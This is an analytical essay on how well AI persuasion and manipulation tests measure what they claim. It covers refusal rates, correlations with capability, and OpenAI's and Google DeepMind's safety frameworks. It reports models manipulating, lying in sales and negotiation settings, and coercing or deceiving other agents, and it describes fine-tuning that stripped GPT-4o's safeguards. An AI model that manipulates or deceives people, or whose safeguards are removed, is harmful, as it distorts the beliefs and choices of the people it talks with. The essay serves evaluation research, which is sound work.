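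Every model attempted persuasion on all the harmless topics. o3, o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku almost always refused to argue for clearly harmful acts, such as murder and torture. Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted persuasion on these topics about 30 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o did so on 59 of 100. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to help with the same 100 acts, it refused every time. So a model's refusal to help with an act is poor evidence that it will refuse to persuade someone else to do it.

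The automated judge is accurate enough to count attempts at persuasion. On a sample of messages that left out obvious refusals, it matched the majority view of three researchers 84 per cent of the time, with a kappa of .66. But it could not grade how hard a model was trying. When the researchers told models to persuade at one of 100 levels of intensity and asked the judge to identify the level, it was right no more than 2 per cent of the time. The test therefore can't also be used to measure persuasive ability.

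Willingness can change quickly, because developers can retrain a model to refuse. According to *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, a post from the research organisation FAR.AI, newer versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT and Claude made far fewer attempts to persuade after the developers learned of the results. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, February 2026) reported that recent GPT and Claude models complied with almost no requests on extreme topics, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly all. These models' skill at persuasion is unlikely to have moved in the same directions over those months.

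People can also remove a model's reluctance. Kowal and colleagues used OpenAI's customer fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o to ignore its safeguards. Its refusal rates on the five kinds of harmful topic fell from between 10 and 40 per cent to between 0 and 3 per cent. A low score that comes from refusals therefore shows what the released version will do for an ordinary user, but it is much weaker evidence of what someone could get the model to do with some effort.

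A model's willingness to influence others also varies with the kind of influence. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) tested models' attempts to influence other AI agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 13 per cent of persuasion tasks, 69 per cent of deception tasks and 95 per cent of coercion tasks in three of the settings. A score averaged across all three kinds of task would depend mostly on how many of each the researchers included.

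### Persuasion without instructions

All nine tests in the comparison tell the model to persuade. A model might also persuade when a user only wants advice, which involves neither ability nor willingness in the sense used so far. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, looked for this behavior in 6,000 simulated conversations with five models. They turned 40 Reddit posts about marketing, politics, mental health and general knowledge into opening questions, and had a language model play users who responded in 15 styles, such as arguing or venting.

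Another model then labelled each reply with techniques from a list of 40. Of 7,657 replies, 7,654 contained at least one technique. The most common was an appeal to logic, found in 69 per cent of replies. Of 372 popular comments people wrote on the same posts, 63 per cent contained at least one technique and 23 per cent appealed to logic. Telling the models to be persuasive increased appeals to logic by about 8 percentage points and selective framing by 18, and almost eliminated invitations to reflect on the question.

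The headline figure is less alarming than it sounds, partly because the list of persuasion techniques includes encouragement, compliments and logical appeals. Even explaining why the sky is blue may well count as persuading. Poungpeth and colleagues acknowledge that finding a technique in a message doesn't mean the message persuades anyone. The models' replies may also have been longer than the Reddit comments, which would give them more chances to contain at least one technique. Almost every reply scores the maximum, so the measure can't show which models are more inclined to persuade.

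The shift in techniques is more informative, because if models argue differently when nobody asks them to persuade, then tests that include such a request give a biased sample of ordinary conversation. To find out whether an assistant gradually influences the millions of people who ask it for advice, researchers would need an experiment that measures people's opinions before and after such advice. None of the nine tests resembles this experiment.

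### How much of the agreement is general capability

Persuasion tests can also agree because more capable models tend to do better on them. To check for this, Dementaviciute and colleagues tested every model on knowledge and reasoning and on following instructions, then averaged the results into a general capability score. The rankings from five of the eight reliable persuasion tests correlated between .58 and .90 with this score. Subjective Opinion correlated more strongly with the capability score (.90) than with any other persuasion test. The capability score alone could therefore have roughly predicted which models would do best on it.

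False Claim went the other way, at −.57, because the more capable models declined its task more often. MakeMePay was unrelated to capability.

A partial correlation estimates how closely two tests would agree among equally capable models:

(*r* − *st*) / √((1 − *s*²)(1 − *t*²))

Let *r* be the correlation between two tests, and *s* and *t* their correlations with capability. The product *st* is the correlation we would expect if the tests had only capability in common. For Subjective Opinion and Reduce Meat, *r* is .56 and *st* is .90 × .63 = .57, so no agreement remains after removing capability. For False Claim and Reduce Meat, *r* is −.11 and *st* is −.57 × .63 = −.36, so removing capability raises the correlation to .39. Across all pairs, removing capability lowered the average correlation from .25 to .15.

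The lower figure shows that these tests share little information beyond what capability explains. Treating it as the true figure would be a mistake, because if more capable models argue better, removing the effect of capability also removes part of their persuasive ability.

### Argument against manipulation

The clearest pattern is that the correlations between tests depended on the type of task. The five tests of rational persuasion had an average correlation of .56 with one another. The three reliable tests of manipulation had an average correlation of .03 with one another and .06 with the rational persuasion tests. Claude Fable 5.1 ranked in the top two on four of the five rational persuasion tests and in the bottom two on all three manipulation tests.

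Much of the agreement among the rational tests may come from capability. If capability were all they shared, the correlation between any two of them would be the product of their correlations with capability, and the average would be about .42. That leaves a little agreement for a shared skill at argument to explain.

Dementaviciute and colleagues rightly call the split only indicative. Three manipulation tests give only three correlations to average. Eight tests can be divided into groups of five and three in only 56 ways, and the reported *p*-value of .036 means that 2 of the 56 gave a gap at least as large as this one. The researchers tried eighteen ways of grouping the tests, and correcting for that raised *p* to .39. The gap also shrank by about two thirds when they removed either capability or refusals. So the split may mostly reflect which models are capable and which refuse, rather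 than a difference between arguing and manipulating.

Other evidence suggests that manipulation isn't a single trait. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) tested six models in six settings, including a sales conversation, a debate, and a negotiation over how to split 100 tokens. They ranked the models by how much each one manipulated when the instructions allowed it. Across the first five settings, the average rank correlation was .055. The model that manipulated most in the debate manipulated least when selling.

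With six models, individual correlations are almost meaningless. If the rankings were unrelated, the average of the ten correlations would usually fall between about −.28 and .28. The result is consistent with no agreement, but nearly as consistent with the weak agreement of .25 in the larger study.

The settings also differ in what they measure. The debate score is how far the model shifted the beliefs of three simulated jurors, which is close to persuasive effect. The sales score is the share of factual questions that the model answered falsely or misleadingly, whether or not the buyer believed the answers. A third setting measures how little a model contributes to a common fund, and a fourth measures how much its private ratings favour a candidate to whom it is secretly connected. A model can score highly on the last two without convincing anyone. It would be surprising if these measures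 agreed, so the study is better evidence against a general tendency to behave badly than against a general ability to persuade.

Zaman and colleagues also found that the conditions within one setting can change how models rank. In the negotiation, Llama 3.3 lied less often than any other model overall. When the researchers added a penalty large enough to make lying a bad choice, the other five almost stopped lying, but Llama hardly changed. Llama therefore looks like the most or the least honest model depending on the size of the penalty. *Inter-Agent Influence* similarly found no clear leader in persuasion, deception or coercion, because the order of the models changed with both the setting and the agent they were trying to influence.

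### The same problem in other benchmarks

Persuasion tests may agree with each other no less than other AI safety tests do. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 56 benchmarks on 53 models and analysed the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings. Benchmarks labelled as testing the same capability, such as reasoning or knowledge, agreed well, but those with different capability labels agreed about as well, so the labels may not refer to separate abilities. Benchmarks for safety properties such as bias and refusal often agreed weakly even when they had the same label.

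One popular bias benchmark may partly measure reasoning ability. In one question, the model reads that Maria and John go to the gym together and is asked who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might say John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Across models, accuracy on this benchmark correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks.

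Desai and colleagues also found that how a benchmark is scored can matter more than its subject. They predicted the correlation between two benchmarks from whether they had the same label and whether they had the same format, such as multiple choice or free answers scored by a language model. Format had about twice the weight of the label (.275 against .138). When they compared model-judged benchmarks with the rest, format had a weight of .526 and the label no longer helped predict the correlation.

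This seems to contradict Dementaviciute and colleagues, who found that persuasion tests with the same kind of scorer agreed no better than others. But only 5 of their 28 pairs of tests had the same kind of scorer, so they could easily have missed an effect of the size Desai and colleagues found. The larger Desai study is probably the better guide on this point, although it left out conversational tests.

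### One capacity or several

A developer could argue that low agreement does not show the tests are flawed. Persuading someone to eat less meat, tricking them into saying a codeword and extracting money from them may be different skills, and each test could measure its own skill well. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that weak correlations among their benchmarks may likewise reflect the nature of a safety concept rather than a badly made test.

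An average correlation of .25 among the eight tests is strong evidence against the idea that they all measure a single capacity, persuasiveness. But it doesn't show that any particular test fails to measure what it was designed to measure. MakeMePay, for example, might still predict very well how a model would do at fraud.

Persuasion tests that don't correlate can still be combined into a useful score if each one matters for the same decision. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score for newborn babies, which adds up five signs that needn't correlate with one another. But the parts need weights that someone can defend, and a simple average of persuasion tests has none. Scores on Subjective Opinion rise with capability while scores on False Claim fall, so the two trends would partly cancel out in an average. A highly capable model that declines to lie could then get the same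 score as a mediocre one that does whatever it is told.

However, the reply proves less than a developer might want, because it is compatible with any result. Tests that agree can be said to measure the same skill, and tests that disagree can be said to measure different ones. To make the reply testable, researchers have to predict which tests should agree. Checking such a prediction for fraud, for instance, would require at least two fraud tests with different stories, persuadees and scoring methods. None of the three reliable manipulation tests has a second test of this kind to compare it with. Mislead Debate could have been one for False Claim, since a model has to defend something untrue in both, but its ranking was too unstable.

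The evidence from within single tests is mixed. In False Claim, the model rankings for each of the eleven strategies were similar to the ranking on the whole test, with correlations from .64 to .95. This consistency could reflect a single skill, or it could reflect willingness, since a model that declines to support a falsehood with one strategy probably declines with the others too. In Reduce Meat, the model rankings differed between the two personas, although the task was the same. If changing the simulated listener's personality is enough to call for a different skill, there could be as many skills as there are listeners, and a test of any one skill would be of little use.

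Some of the apparent variety among the tests also comes from models refusing the task. False Claim agreed with the other tests once the researchers counted only genuine attempts, so its earlier disagreement largely reflected which models were willing to spread falsehoods rather than a separate skill at doing so. It would make sense to remove open and indirect refusals from every test and see how many distinct rankings remain before concluding that persuasion consists of many capacities. Dementaviciute and colleagues could do this fully for only one of the nine tests.

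## What release decisions ask of a persuasion score

A developer has to decide whether to release a model before anyone knows whether persuasion is one capacity or several. A persuasion score that is valid for one use may not help with another. Suppose a new model moves opinions about a car ban by 6 points and its predecessor moved them by 5. If the difference is larger than chance would likely produce, a researcher can infer that the new model is slightly more persuasive on that task. The developer wants to infer that the model is safe to release, and a regulator wants to infer that the developer has assessed the risk properly. The developer and the regulator both need much more evidence than the score.

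### OpenAI's removal of persuasion

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how the company tests its models for dangerous abilities. In the first version, OpenAI tracked persuasion along with cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It graded each from "low" to "critical", and it gave o1 a "medium" for persuasion.

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025, when it released the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Under this version, OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, impossible to bring about with older tools, and either immediate or irremediable. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI states that persuasion risks don't fit the criteria, but it doesn't assess them against each one. Severity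 alone might exclude election manipulation, which need not kill anyone or cause financial damage that anyone can calculate.

When OpenAI requires a risk to be measurable, it is in effect asking for construct validity, because it wants tests that "closely track the potential for the severe harm". OpenAI would have struggled to meet that standard with its own persuasion ratings, though it didn't give this as a reason for the removal.

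Persuasion didn't become one of the framework's "research categories" either, which cover risks that OpenAI considers too poorly understood to track but still wants to prepare for. The company also dropped the grades "low" and "medium" because they played no operational part in its work, so o1's grade probably had few consequences. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would handle persuasion through its Model Spec (its rules for how models should behave), limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

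OpenAI returned to the subject in May 2026, when it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks. The bar for severe harm is much lower in this framework, which counts a material contribution to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. OpenAI set out capability tiers for the other three risks but none for manipulation, where it calls its approach exploratory.

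OpenAI began rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August 2026, after a security breach and signs that its model Astra was nearing a critical level of cyber capability, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The reasons were unrelated to persuasion. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from 1 September, still links to the April 2025 announcement, so the removal of persuasion from the framework appears to stand.

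### Google DeepMind's threshold and experiments

Five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to version 3 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. Under the current version, 3.1 (Google DeepMind, 2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in identified high-stakes contexts, and if this could reasonably result in additional harm on a severe scale compared with a world without generative AI.

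Google DeepMind also calls its threshold exploratory. It recommends only moderately strict protection against theft of a model that reaches it, because manipulation causes harm slowly and society can defend itself. Those same features would be reasons not to track the risk at all under OpenAI's criterion, which requires harm to be immediate or impossible to remedy. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework also introduced lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and another covers models that might escape human control, but none covers manipulation.

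*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine studies that the company ran with more than 10,000 people in the UK, the US and India to find out how manipulative its models can be. Researchers recorded each participant's attitude, then randomly assigned them to one of three conditions: no AI, a conversation with a model that steered them without explicit instructions to manipulate, or a conversation with a model that had such instructions. The researchers then measured attitudes again and gave participants a chance to act.

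*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) lists different actions for each subject: signing a petition and donating for public policy, investing a study bonus for finance, and buying a supplement for health. For policy and health, the researchers also recorded whether a participant's original belief or preference grew stronger or flipped. Measuring actions as well as beliefs covers much more of the construct than a rating does. It also avoids relying on opinions alone, which is wise because opinion change predicted signatures poorly in the British petition experiments.

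Two AI conditions let researchers separate the effect of talking to the model from the effect of telling it to manipulate. Suppose 20 per cent of people invest their bonus when they don't talk to an AI, 32 per cent when they talk to the model and it hasn't been told to manipulate them, and 35 per cent when it has. The conversation then adds 12 percentage points, and the instructions add only 3 more. Whether the 12 points count as manipulation depends on how researchers define manipulation.

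King defines harmful manipulation as exploiting emotional and cognitive vulnerabilities to trick people into harmful choices, and beneficial persuasion as using facts to help people choose in their own interest. Because each definition combines a method with an outcome, neither covers a model that uses accurate but one-sided facts to talk someone into a bad investment. This gap is important because models persuade especially well when they supply many facts.

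The researchers also counted manipulative tactics in the transcripts. Models used the most when explicitly told to manipulate. King calls the use of these tactics propensity, and distinguishes it from efficacy, which is success in changing minds. The models were least effective on health, and success in one domain did not predict success in another.

### The EU Code and current system cards

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice names harmful manipulation as a systemic risk that providers of the most capable models commit to assessing, as Dementaviciute and colleagues report. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI's public summary of how it meets the Code, defines the risk as the strategic distortion of human behaviour and gives influence operations and election interference as examples. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm for its other three systemic risks,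 but says it is still at an early stage of working out how to assess manipulation.

Other developers report on manipulation in their models' safety documents. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) includes manipulation among four risk domains, and King says that the human experiments are the foundation for those tests. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses manipulation alongside cybersecurity and weapons risks. Two documents may use quite different tests under the same heading. Dementaviciute and colleagues advise regulators to ask which tasks the developer used, what it asked the model to do, and how it scored refusals.

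### A validity argument for a low-risk claim

A developer's argument that a new model does not add serious manipulation risk has four steps when put in Kane's form.

| Step | Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | In the test, the model changed beliefs and behaviour by less than a limit fixed in advance | Random assignment, a suitable control group, a determined attempt to make the model manipulate, and an interval that lies below the limit |
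| Generalisation | The model would do no better on other tasks or topics, or with other kinds of listener | Low results in every context where the developer fears harm, or proof that one context predicts another |
| Extrapolation | The model would do no better with real audiences | Comparisons with outcomes outside paid studies, including vulnerable people and long contact |
| Decision | An effect this small is no reason to hold the model back | A limit tied to an amount of harm, a rule for doubtful cases, and someone with the power to block a release |

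If a regulator thought each of the four steps was 80 per cent likely to hold, independently of the others, the implied chance that all four hold would be about 41 per cent.

The published tests are strongest at the scoring step. Google DeepMind's studies used random assignment and recorded what people did with money as well as what they said. But OpenAI's old rating tests can't support this step because they didn't measure whether anyone changed their mind.

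A claim of low risk needs a precise estimate, since a small study can miss a real effect. The public policy study in India had 1,024 participants. If the researchers divided them equally among the three conditions and about 30 per cent signed the petition, the margin of error for the difference between two conditions would be about 7 percentage points. A measured difference of zero would then be compatible with a real effect of 6 percentage points. Combining three countries of similar size reduces the margin to about 4 points. Whether that is precise enough depends on the limit set for the release decision.

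A developer can also get a low score by not trying very hard to make the model manipulate. For the capabilities it tracks, OpenAI tests a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, gives it the best available tools, and still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. Persuasion tests need the same approach. Google DeepMind told its models to manipulate, but a plain instruction may not bring out the most a model can do. In the British experiments on political issues, better prompts and further training made models considerably more persuasive.

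Generalisation is harder to support, because King found that results in one domain did not predict results in another. She takes this as validation of testing each high-stakes area separately. That seems right, but it also means that a low score in finance is weak evidence about elections. Suppose a model is dangerously persuasive in one of ten high-stakes contexts. A developer who tests three of the ten at random will miss the dangerous one 70 per cent of the time. Developers can improve those odds by testing the contexts they fear most, if they have thought of the right ones. King also lists what Google DeepMind has yet to study, including deeply held personal beliefs, images, audio, video, and models that act as agents.

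King describes the materials as the first "empirically validated toolkit" for measuring this kind of manipulation in the real world, but according to a note in the same post, behaviour in the lab doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it. The studies validate the toolkit by showing that it can detect effects on participants, which supports using it to score models. They don't show that a model that persuades people to invest a bonus could also persuade them to invest their savings.

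Experiments with paid participants probably overstate how far a model could shift an election, since campaign contact has so little effect in the field, but they may understate how much it could influence a lonely person who talks to it every evening for a year. Google DeepMind's threshold covers change "over the course of interactions", so evidence about long contact is relevant to it. A developer could look for such evidence in reports of fraud and other misuse, and check whether models with higher test scores appear in them more often for the same amount of use.

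A release decision needs a limit, but Google DeepMind's definition of its threshold doesn't give a figure for what counts as a substantial change in belief. The company sets alert thresholds to warn it when a model may be approaching the danger level, and these can draw on expert judgement as well as test results. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the research organisation GovAI, objects that the framework doesn't specify who can block a release or when outside experts would become involved.

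A release decision may depend more on how a developer handles doubtful cases than on the test itself. OpenAI says that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out. Google DeepMind considers the risk acceptable when its assessment indicates that a model hasn't reached any threshold, although its alert thresholds leave some margin. On today's evidence about manipulation, hardly any capable model would pass if OpenAI applied its cautious rule, while most would probably pass under Google DeepMind's.

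The claim that a model "adds" no serious risk also depends on what the model is compared with. Google DeepMind defines its threshold relative to a world without generative AI, but when deciding whether to release a model that has reached it, the company may consider what other public models can already do. This is reasonable for a single release, since withholding a model achieves little if an equally manipulative one is freely available, but it works badly for a series of releases. If five models each added 2 points to the persuasive effect of the last, every one would pass a 3-point limit, and together they would add 10 points.

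### Thresholds or monitoring

OpenAI's case for monitoring is strongest for influence operations. Their effect depends on how many people see the messages, which accounts spread them and whether anyone notices the operation, and a developer can't observe any of this before release. The evidence that exposure varies far more than persuasiveness supports OpenAI's case. A capability threshold could also hold back a model whose skill at explaining would be useful in health campaigns. If persuasion tests rank the strongest models in unrelated orders, a developer could reasonably doubt that any of those tests should decide a release.

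Critics objected when OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework. Fortune (2025) quoted Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, who thought that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators instead of a core risk. One reason to measure persuasion before release is that monitoring has limits. A company can watch for coordinated accounts on its own service, but if it releases a model's weights, other people can run the model where the company can't see it. Because monitoring typically starts from signs of misuse, it can also miss harm that breaks no rule, such as an assistant that gradually shifts the views of people who ask it for advice. A randomised experiment doesn't depend on those signs, because it measures changes in what people believe or do.

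Usage policies and refusals mainly limit a model's willingness to persuade, and a developer can set a capability threshold without limiting that willingness. Kowal and colleagues found GPT models far less willing than Gemini 3 Pro to persuade on extreme topics, even though OpenAI had already dropped persuasion from its framework and Google DeepMind had added its capability threshold. On this evidence, OpenAI's safeguards worked better for ordinary users. But retraining can remove a model's refusals, and then its ability to persuade matters again.

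Neither testing nor monitoring replaces the other, and a developer that relies on either should have to show that it works. A count of the campaigns that monitoring has stopped doesn't show how many it missed, but the developer can estimate that number by comparing two independent searches. Suppose the developer finds 60 campaigns, outside investigators find 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The developer found two thirds of the campaigns that the investigators found. If it found the same share of all campaigns, there were about 90, and it missed about 30. The number missed would probably be higher, because both searches tend to find the campaigns that are easy to spot.
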